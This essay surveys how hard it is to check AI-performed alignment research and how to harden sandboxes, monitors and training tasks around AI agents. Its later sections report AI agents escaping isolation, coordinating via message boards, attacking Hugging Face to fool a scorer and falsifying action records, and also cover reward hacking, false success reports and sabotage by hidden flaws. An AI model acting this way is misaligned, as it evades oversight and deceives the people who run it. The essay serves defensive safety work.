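Human researchers also make mistakes that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect this problem to be worse when AI systems do the research: optimisation pressure, mistakes unlike those humans make, correlated research, the volume of output, and arguments that people can't evaluate.

Optimisation pressure is the strongest reason to expect reviewers to miss errors in automated research. Imagine that an agent's early papers contain ten kinds of error and that reviewers notice eight of them. Training on the reviewers' approval removes those eight. The papers are now better, but the reviewers don't notice the two kinds that remain and may conclude that nothing is wrong. Something similar has already happened in training against rubrics, where the judge's score kept rising while the quality of the answers fell. Human researchers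 also write to please reviewers, but reviews don't directly modify their brains the way training modifies a model.

An alien mistake is one that a person would be unlikely to make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so information could leak in ways no reviewer would think to check. But unfamiliar errors are not always hard to spot. Anyone who looks at the file name in the first example will see the problem, and reviewers could add it to a checklist after the first case.

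Agents that share weights, training data or a reward model may share blind spots. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) found that even models from different companies can propose similar experiments. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small follow-up experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team. For one paper, the four largest models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, produced eight sets of proposals, and all eight began with a check of the same argument. The check was an obvious choice that human researchers might also have made, so the agreement doesn't show that the models make the same errors. It does suggest that adding a second company's model provides less independence than a developer might hope.

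A high volume of research means more errors, more hurried reviewers, and more ways for studies to depend on one another. But agents that can produce hundreds of experiments can also repeat them. Kanke deleted the results that came with each experiment and reran the evaluation on a fresh machine. This is an easy way to catch invented numbers, but it can't catch misinterpretations of sensible ones.

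The worry about arguments that people can't follow is the most speculative. Bowkis and colleagues expect that aligning a system far beyond human ability might require unfamiliar concepts, or rules of thumb learned from more data than anyone could read. Computer-checked proofs are a partial answer, because a person can trust one without following every step. However, checking a proof doesn't show whether the theorem's assumptions are true of a real model.

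Bowkis and colleagues cite false mathematical proofs and oversold results as evidence that agents already produce bad research. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Both models date from spring 2026. The rates include only errors that people could detect, so they provide little evidence about errors that nobody can find.

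### Ten papers that share an assumption

To illustrate the aggregation problem, suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming before any research is done. Agents then write ten papers that each test the model, and all ten favour safety. Each paper had a 90% chance of favouring safety if the model is safe and a 45% chance if it is scheming.

Each result is twice as likely if the model is safe, so it halves the odds of scheming. If the papers are independent of one another, ten of them divide the odds by 2^10, or 1,024:

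odds of scheming = (0.2 / 0.8) × (1 / 1,024) = 1 / 4,096

The chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%, which looks reassuring.

Now let all ten papers rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a theory called the persona selection model, which explains an assistant's behaviour by the character it learned to play in training. If the assumption is false, the tests can't detect scheming, and each paper favours safety with probability 0.9 whether or not the model schemes. Ten favourable papers are then less surprising for a scheming model:

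odds of scheming = (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.9 × 1 / 1,024 + 0.1) ≈ 0.025

The chance is about 2.5%, roughly 100 times higher than before. No individual paper has changed, and none contains a mistake.

| How the ten favourable papers are related | Chance that the model is scheming |
|---|---|
| Independent | About 0.02% |
| Two groups of five, each resting on its own assumption | About 0.4% |
| All resting on one assumption | About 2.5% |

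More papers of the same kind hardly help. Five would have brought the chance to 3.1%, ten bring it to 2.5%, and a thousand would leave it at 2.4%. Reducing the doubt about the assumption from 10% to 5% would lower the chance to about 1.3%. A developer in this position should therefore spend its next month testing the assumption or finding a method that doesn't need it. An automated research programme that counted favourable papers would instead produce more papers that rely on the assumption.

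The calculation is easy because the example states the shared assumption and its probability, but in practice researchers may not know that an assumption is shared. According to Bowkis and colleagues, a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them appear related, and this pattern of dependence can change suddenly. For instance, if a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had treated this as impossible would fail at once.

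An agent could select a few key papers so that people have less to combine, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's choice. Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies sometimes use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions and with what probability. These would make the arithmetic above routine, but someone still has to think of the assumption and add it to the diagram.

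### Judging research proposals

Choosing what to study is one of the few hard-to-supervise tasks that has been measured directly. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. They started from 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship and used Claude Opus 4.6 to infer the questions that might have prompted them. The model then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs.

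When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher shared that preference 53% of the time before discussion and 49% of the time after it, both about what chance would give. Agreement was higher when a researcher reported strong confidence, at 59% before discussion and 68% after. But these cases made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons, so even a careful process gave no dependable answer for most pairs of proposals.

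Baig and colleagues tested the models only on the 92 pairs that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other experts would agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the worst matched about 41%. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by about ten points either way, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance and the other models were indistinguishable from chance.

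Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Part of the models' difficulty may come from a correctable habit. Baig and colleagues told the models not to judge a proposal by how well it answered the question that had prompted it, but the models often did so anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall score, it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. Hiding the question from the models raised their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. More reasoning also helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting, but didn't help most of the other models tested at several settings.

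TASTE measures agreement with expert opinion, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which opinions were right. Working alone, the researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered view. The recorded discussions suggest that more time would settle only some disputes. About 17% of disagreements arose because somebody had misread the proposal, and 23% because the researchers made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would generalise. Another 21% arose because they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which no experiment can resolve.

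A narrower task is judging whether an experiment could test its hypothesis at all. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 1,099 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, removed the results and asked 12 models whether the research plans were sound. The models approved 74% of the plans from papers that reviewers had rated poorly on methods. When told to be strict, they approved only 20% of these plans but also rejected 64% of the good ones.

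If half of all plans were good, 55% of those approved under the ordinary instructions would be good, and 64% under the strict ones. Neither is much better than approving every plan. The conference reviewers had seen the results, which may have influenced their ratings, but the models still approved 65% of the plans that machine-learning researchers rejected after seeing only the plans. The newest models in the study were from early 2026, so current ones may be better.

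### Designing experiments for a fixed problem

Models look much stronger once someone has chosen the problem and the score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested them on eight AI research tasks, including selecting pretraining data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested described an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, ran it and reported the result, so the tested model's coding ability didn't affect the measurement. The tested model then planned another experiment, and the cycle repeated until it had used 40 hours of computing time on one chip.

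Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt served as the baseline. The main measure is the computing time the best expert used divided by the computing time a model needs to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

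Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it matched the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours, at roughly one-thirtieth of the cost. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it is fairly clear that the model was faster than the expert, but uncertain by how much. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only every 14.6 months, so the recent acceleration is in how quickly models reach a good result rather than in the quality of that result.

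This is compatible with near-random choices in TASTE. A model in TasteVal can start with a poor idea, see a low score an hour later and try something else. In TASTE it has to compare two ideas before anyone has tried either, and the proposals may address different problems. TASTE also scores models on agreement with experts, so a model that disagrees loses points even if it is right, whereas in TasteVal it can prove the experts wrong by getting a higher score. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback, and note that this may make automation look more advanced than it is.

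In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) report the same split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

In Kanke's study, the agents chose their own questions and then ranked their five experiments. AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new. The agents' top-ranked experiment matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that choosing it worked better than choosing the experiment the agent had written down first.

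AI systems can do well at some tasks even when feedback is slow. Forecasters wait weeks or months to learn whether they were right, yet Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs performed almost as well as ten professionals. In spring 2025 the professionals had been clearly ahead. Combining more forecasts did not make up for weak ones, since a team of all 274 programs did much worse than the best ten. Forecasting questions do eventually get answers, though, and developers can use old questions to improve their programs. They may never learn whether a model was scheming, or may learn it too late.

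### Interpreting results and doing a whole job

Even a finished experiment needs interpretation. Kanke had each agent state in advance what result would count as a success. Four sets of proposals for one paper tested whether a model's own errors harm its later output more than random errors do. Three set the threshold at a difference of five percentage points and passed, while the fourth set it at eight points and failed. All three AI reviewers interpreted all four results as supporting the same hypothesis. Counting only passes and failures would have wrongly suggested that the results disagreed.

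The same problem affects comparisons between agents. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed the tests they set for their own experiments 25% of the time, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. But the two OpenAI models usually set stricter tests, and they also proposed most of the ideas that reviewers considered far from obvious. An agent rewarded for passing its own tests would have a reason to set easier ones and run more obvious experiments.

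Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, which require a model to gather context and use tools. Epoch grades the results by the standards it expects of people. In October, the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

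*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models. None met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

A reader of the finished report could overlook the faults in how models did the research tasks. Models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan to have one copy of a model review another's research. Epoch's tasks are not alignment research, but an overall safety assessment also requires picking out the findings that matter from a large body of evidence.

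### Proposed answers

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must become reliable at hard-to-supervise tasks, and that human approval is not a good enough signal to train them. One alternative is to train on an easier, related task and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests might come to understand what makes models honest, and so become better at designing new tests.

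It might also learn only how models behave in those particular tests. A developer who can't judge the new designs can't directly tell which has happened. Some people in the field expect training on a widening range of checkable tasks to carry over to the rest of research, and point out that models already write well. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are good judges of writing, so models could have learned it from direct feedback. Validating the approach would require a theory that predicts when skills carry over, or a better way to check the hard task itself.

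Scalable oversight aims to provide that check by breaking a judgement into smaller ones or having models argue about it. Breaking it up helps if the smaller judgements are easier than the original, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. For example, one smaller judgement might be how well results from a deliberately flawed model apply to an ordinary one, and experts could disagree about that as much as about the whole assessment. The answers are also probabilities that depend on one another, so combining them raises the problem of the ten papers again.

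In a more unusual proposal, an agent would periodically replace a large collection of papers with a few new studies designed to contain the same findings. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and its accuracy would measure how much the new studies had preserved. People would have less to read and fewer hidden dependencies to consider. But a perfect summary would also preserve any false assumption the original papers shared.

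Researchers can also test agents on finished projects whose results the agents have never seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could find a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The paper's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", is a warning against relying on agents' own accounts of their progress.

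Such a test is useful because the result is known, but only if the agent hasn't memorised it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* suggests checking for this by giving a model only a paper's title and authors and asking for as many details as it can recall. Giving the same prompt to an older model that can't have seen the paper shows how much a model could get right by guessing. Published papers also mostly report ideas that worked, so they offer little practice in recognising dead ends. In alignment, the published conclusion may itself be wrong.

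### Why evaluation may be manageable

Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay on automating alignment research is more optimistic about evaluation. Carlsmith mainly considers AI systems about as good as the best human researchers, and people should usually be able to follow these systems' arguments. This makes incomprehensible arguments much less of a concern, at least for the first systems to do alignment research.

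Carlsmith also points out that people can evaluate research by the process that produced it as well as by the result. A developer could study how an agent was trained, how it does on related problems with known answers, and what its internal activity suggests about its reasoning. A safety assessment that nobody can check line by line might still deserve some trust if the same agent had a long record of sound assessments in cases that people could check. That record would be weaker evidence if the agent behaved differently when it recognised a test.

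The essay mainly proposes that developers automate empirical research first, because Carlsmith thinks it is easier to evaluate than conceptual research. They could then use the results to improve their evaluation of the rest. Agents could run large numbers of experiments on which oversight methods catch errors and on how training on one task affects another. They could also build better tools for reading a model's internal activity. This work would target the same gaps that Bowkis and colleagues identify in the proposed answers, and many of the experiments have measurable outcomes.

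The disagreement is therefore partly about how much hidden judgement empirical research involves. TASTE gives Bowkis and colleagues some support, since all its proposals were empirical and experts' first opinions of them agreed only 53% of the time. But those experts were predicting the value of research that nobody had done. Carlsmith's argument depends on people's ability to evaluate completed research, which ought to be easier because they can see its methods and results.

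Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that would test this more directly. One team instructs an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. Comparing the share of errors that the second team misses in empirical and conceptual papers would indicate whether Carlsmith's order of work is safe. The experiment would still measure only errors that somebody knew how to plant, and an honest agent's worst mistake could be one that neither team would recognise.

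## Hardening the computers and training environments around AI systems

Much alignment research is hard to check because nobody can score the result. Security flaws are usually easier to check, because an engineer can run the program and watch it fail. This has helped AI agents make fast progress at hardening software, networks and training environments. The other roles depend on hardening, since an AI auditor or monitor is a program running on computers that someone could break into.

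### What needs protecting

The table lists the main things a developer has to protect.

| What needs protecting | What a weakness could allow | How this undermines other work |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copying or altering the model | Monitors can't watch a stolen copy, and an earlier audit doesn't cover an altered one |
| Training code and data | Changing ratings, examples or settings | The model learns something that the raters and researchers didn't choose |
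| Sandboxes | Reaching the internet or other computers | A test can harm real people, and an agent can look up the answers |
| Monitoring systems | Editing records or switching off alarms | Reviewers see nothing wrong |
| Training tasks and their scorers | Scoring well without doing the task | Training rewards cheating, and automated researchers pursue a false score |

An intruder may be an outsider or the model itself. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they attacked several of these targets at once. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how their scoring program worked so they could fool it. They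 also developed ways to falsify the record of their actions.

### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

Suppose a program reserves space for a 100-character name but never checks the name's length. An agent might find this flaw by reading the code or by fuzzing, which means running the program on huge numbers of unusual inputs and watching for crashes. The agent then writes a short test that enters a 120-character name and crashes the program every time. Without such a test, the software's maintainers would have to work out for themselves whether the flaw was real, because language models can write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist.

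Next, the agent writes a patch that rejects names longer than 100 characters. It repeats the crash test, then runs the program's existing tests. A patch that rejected names longer than 50 characters would also stop the crash, but it would lock out some users, and the existing tests would reveal this only if one of them used a name that long. After the maintainers accept the patch and release a new version, users still have to install it.

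DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested how well AI systems could do the technical part of this work. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of real software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. The rules prohibited human help, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%. In the final they also found 18 real flaws and wrote patches for 11 of them. These are combined totals, so a single system would have found and patched fewer.

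DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task, but that understates the cost per flaw, because each proof, patch or assessed report counted as a separate success and several teams could score on the same flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending of $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws. Companies pay outsiders anything from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for a flaw.

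Google has separate AI agents for finding and fixing security flaws. In August 2025, it announced that Big Sleep had found its first 20 flaws in widely used software. Two months later, Google DeepMind reported that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that people had reviewed all of them. CodeMender can also remove a whole class of flaws. In one image library, it added annotations that make the compiler insert length checks like the one missing from the example above.

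### More flaws than people can fix

In April 2026 Anthropic gave organisations that maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a report on the first weeks, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

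Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The numbers fell sharply at each step.

| Stage reached by May 22, 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real, at any severity | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
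| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The model correctly identified a flaw in 90.6% of the cases checked, but was also right about its high severity in only 62.4%. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. People had not checked some of the 530 reports before they were sent, because certain maintainers preferred to receive them immediately.

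Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to timing, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but later figures weaken that explanation. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by a security company, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records in November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes to those records. The true number of fixes is probably higher, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it.

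It is difficult to tell how many of these findings matter. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported in October that Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws, which presumably includes those partners found in their own software. In June, Schneier's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without releasing the details. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received. The 90.6% figure doesn't hold for every project, though heavily checked software like curl is probably among the hardest cases.

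Organisations fix flaws faster when they find them in their own code. Companies using Claude Security, which ran on a weaker model than Mythos Preview, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tried to separate Mythos Preview's contribution from the effect of Anthropic's spending. It also distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting it, or turning it into a working attack. Epoch combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

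The gain in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded serious flaws at more than three and a half times their 2025 level. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free model use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, which other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

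Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in this work was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. That could still make a large practical difference, since people's time is the bottleneck. The model raises fewer false alarms partly because it can often build a working attack, which proves that a suspected flaw is real. The same ability would also make it better at attacking systems.

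### Escapes at OpenAI, and agents that look for the next one

OpenAI's agents found flaws in its research systems before OpenAI did. The company's sandboxes let agents download software from an internal server so they didn't need the internet. In May 2026, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note on this server asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found the note and left their own. Two weeks later, some agents were using a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

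OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several chances to stop this. A team saw some of the activity in late May. In late June, a security alert led staff to agents using the server as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. After the server failed in early July, OpenAI took it offline, blocked the known openings and resumed testing on July 7. By the next day, agents had found another way to the internet, and within a week they had broken into Hugging Face.

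OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI paused some training, strengthened its sandboxes and began developing automated tests in which its own models attack the sandboxes.

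These changes didn't stop a research model from getting through a gap in the network settings on September 20. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. OpenAI paused its frontier training again.

Before OpenAI resumed training its strongest models on October 1, it cut their training off from the live internet and built an offline imitation in which they could still learn to search and browse. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published later that month, describes how it then had teams of agents attack the new environment. According to InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти знову намагалися обійти ізоляцію* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tests, the agents' task was to reach the internet,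 get into forbidden parts of the system or contact other agents. They worked in copies of OpenAI's infrastructure and had its source code, its settings and notes on possible weaknesses. In some tests they began with full control of the machine that ran the sandbox, to simulate a failure of the inner defences.

The agents processed hundreds of billions of tokens (pieces of text or other data) and found previously unknown flaws. One was in Brotli, a widely used compression library, and its developers began releasing fixes. By November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, this testing had become continual.

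OpenAI also replaced the shutdown arrangements. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The models also stop if the system itself fails, whereas in September a failed shutdown left the model running. The system wouldn't have helped in June, when staff saw the alert and let the test continue, because it acts only after a person or program decides to stop the model.

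The testing shows that AI agents can find serious flaws in a system that skilled engineers have just strengthened, but it can't show how many remain. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in presenting its new defences as sound. Researchers interviewed in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) doubted that better security alone would prevent similar incidents, and OpenAI's own results support them. In repeat tests, giving the model the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses could cut its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, leaving the sandbox far fewer attacks to withstand.

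### Flaws in the training tasks

Models can also learn to exploit flaws in training tasks, much as they learn to exploit a judge's biases. Suppose a task asks for a program that sorts lists, and the scorer tests the program on three lists. A program that only stores those three lists in sorted order gets full marks. Training then makes the model more likely to use this kind of trick in other tasks, including those with sound scorers.

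OpenAI found something similar when it investigated the July incident. During training, one agent that had to recreate a software package broke into the testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward. Attempts to find hidden files and probe the surrounding system became more common as that training run went on. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the later attacks.

Impossible tasks are a related problem. OpenAI unintentionally gave its agents tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach. ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face attack, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. Many agents already had the answer by cheating, but believed the scorer would also check how they got it. They kept attacking Hugging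 Face to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make.

Another possible problem with this test is that the scorer accepted some answers reached in unintended ways. The test's designers told Epoch that only about 60–70% of the tasks can be solved as intended under the standard settings, yet OpenAI's models had at some point answered 78% correctly. The gap could also be explained by OpenAI using different settings.

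An AI reviewer can look for such faults before training begins. It can check that every file the task needs is present, and that the scorer rejects an empty answer and accepts a known correct one. Another agent can try to get full marks without doing the work. Each trick it finds is easy to confirm by checking whether the scorer awards the marks. Li and colleagues' AI judges did similar checks on the tests that Muse Spark built.

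A reviewer will still miss some tricks, as Wen and colleagues did when they designed their weak-to-strong tasks, so developers also need to monitor training and fix the tasks as new tricks appear.

OpenAI is extending its use of scorers that reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This should make agents less likely to attack the systems around them when they get stuck. But if scorers reward giving up as much as a correct answer, agents will have a reason to call difficult tasks impossible. Developers could check for this by including tasks they know are hard but solvable.

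### Why it is hard to show that no flaws remain

A test that crashes a program proves that the program has a flaw, no matter who wrote the test. But even if a program passes a thousand tests, this shows only that those inputs are safe.

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test by Artem Dinaburg, an engineer at Trail of Bits. Dinaburg asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer that people often use as a sandbox. The model found a way out through flaws that were already public. After Dinaburg installed the available updates, it found another way out through flaws whose fixes had not yet reached that version of the operating system. Dinaburg then rebuilt the main components from their newest source code, and the model escaped by combining several flaws, including three that nobody had reported. Someone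 who had stopped after the first update could reasonably have believed that the machine was secure.

Suppose a sandbox has 20 unknown flaws, any one of which would let an agent out, and a review finds each with a probability of 90%. The chance that it finds all 20 is only 12% (0.9^20). If an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each flaw that remains, the attacker will find at least one about 64% of the time:

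1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.5)^20 ≈ 0.64

Raising the review's success rate from 90% to 99% lowers this to about 10%, so more searching helps. But the developer can't calculate its own risk this way because it doesn't know how many flaws there were to begin with.

Unlike a search for bugs, formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. A proof-checking program verifies each step regardless of who wrote the proof, so a developer could accept a proof from a model it doesn't trust.

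The specification can still be incomplete. Imagine a server from which isolated agents download software. The specification requires that the server store a file only if the sender gives a valid password:

for every request r: stored(r) → valid(password(r))

The proof correctly shows that the code checks the password before storing anything. But the agents all have the password because they need it to download software, so they can exchange messages without breaking the rule, by storing files for each other to read. The specification left out the requirement that agents stay isolated. Something similar happened at OpenAI in May, when agents built their first message board with a shared password that OpenAI had given them.

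A better specification would require that nothing an agent receives from the server depends on what another agent does. That would also rule out the second message board, where agents wrote messages in the names of folders. The specification still wouldn't cover the rest of the network or hardware faults. A proof about software normally assumes that the processor works as described, but in Dinaburg's experiment the model also tried to exploit weaknesses in the processor.

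Formal verification has been limited to small, critical programs because it takes so much labour. The proof of seL4, an operating-system core with about 8,700 lines of code, took a research team around 20 person-years, including time spent on the tools. AI agents could do much of this work, with a proof checker catching mistakes in their proofs. People would still have to review the specification carefully, because an agent that wrote it could pass the check by requiring too little of the program.

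### Whether AI labour favours defenders

Attackers also need to find flaws, so an agent that finds them for defenders could help attackers too. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks, so the model that Anthropic gave to defenders would also have been valuable to criminals. Anthropic gives vetted security professionals access with fewer safeguards, which helps defenders only as long as attackers have nothing comparable.

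Security agents also need privileged access, such as the source code and settings that OpenAI gave to its testers. An agent attempting sabotage could report nine flaws, hide a tenth, and still appear to have done good work. Having an unrelated model search the same system would offer some protection, but it would give a second model the same access.

Defenders can look for flaws first, because a company can scan its code before release, while an attacker usually has to wait for the finished product. Flaws fixed at that stage never reach users. Anthropic expects this advantage to make important software far more secure in the long run, although it considers the present period risky because flaws are found quickly but fixed slowly.

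Scanning first is especially useful to the defender if both sides have similar models. Two copies of one model tend to find and miss the same flaws, so a defender who scans first will remove most of what the attacker would have found. The calculation above left this out, because it treated the attacker's chance of finding a flaw as independent of what the review had missed. Correlated errors help the defender here, though they make AI reviewers less useful in most other roles. The advantage lasts until someone has a better model, and then the defender has to scan everything again.

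Events since April give the defenders' case some support. A month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that security specialists had reacted fairly calmly. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had used. But Anthropic had restricted access to the model, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if access were unrestricted.

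The main argument against is that software takes time to repair. Suppose users take 30 days to install a patch. Once the patch is public, an attacker can study it to learn what was wrong. If working out an attack takes 60 days, nearly everyone will have updated in time. If a model reduces this to two days, a user who waits the full 30 is exposed for 28. Defenders also have to test their patches and avoid interrupting services, while an attacker can keep trying after each failure. Fixes already existed for the flaws that let Dinaburg's model escape the second time.

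Restricting access to the strongest models may not slow attackers for long. According to Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand believes that governments and companies can no longer keep these abilities from malicious users. OpenAI expects attackers to deliberately deploy groups of cooperating agents. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company's advice to defenders includes letting agents write security fixes, because people working alone would be too slow.

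So far, AI has sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them, which favours attackers wherever fixes are slow. Volunteers who maintain old software are more exposed than AI developers, who own much of the code around their models, can install a patch the same day and can stop a training run while they do so. But AI developers still rely on other people's software. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a server that was another company's product, and OpenAI learned of its flaws only after the agents had exploited them.

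## How the roles differ in possible harm and in ease of checking

An engineer can check an AI hardener's patch more easily than most other safety work that AI does. But the hardener needs access to the code and settings that every other role depends on, so it could do some of the worst damage. A developer deciding what to delegate therefore has to consider both how easy the work is to check and how much harm the AI could do.

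### The six roles compared

The table gives the usual case for each role, but a developer can change some entries, for example by letting a monitor stop agents as well as report them.

| Role | What the AI may touch | Harm from an honest error | Harm from sabotage | How soon either would show | Can the developer undo it? | Best available validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | The ratings that train the target model | Small if random, large if repeated | A lasting bias in the target model | After training, if at all | Yes, by retraining from saved weights | Human ratings of chosen cases; an audit of the trained model |
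| Judge's assistant | What a person reads before deciding | One wrong judgement | The same kind of fault missed every time | When someone checks the work unaided | Yes, until someone acts on the judgement | Planted faults |
| Auditor | The evidence for releasing a model | A missed flaw | Release of a dangerous model | After release, perhaps through an incident | Partly, by withdrawing the model | Planted flaws; an unrelated auditor |
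| Monitor | Alarms, and sometimes the power to stop an agent | A missed incident or a needless interruption | Cover for an attack | Minutes to months | The records can be searched again, but the harm may remain | Staged incidents; an unrelated monitor |
| Researcher | Training methods, data and conclusions | Wasted computing time, or a wrong safety assessment | A hidden fault in a method, or slow progress | Hours with a reliable score, perhaps never without one | Usually, until a developer relies on the result | Reruns and hidden tests; expert review |
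| Hardener | Code, settings and access to other systems | A remaining flaw | A way in to the weights or the monitors | At the next search or the next attack | The patch yes, a theft no | Repeated attacks, fresh searches, formal proof |

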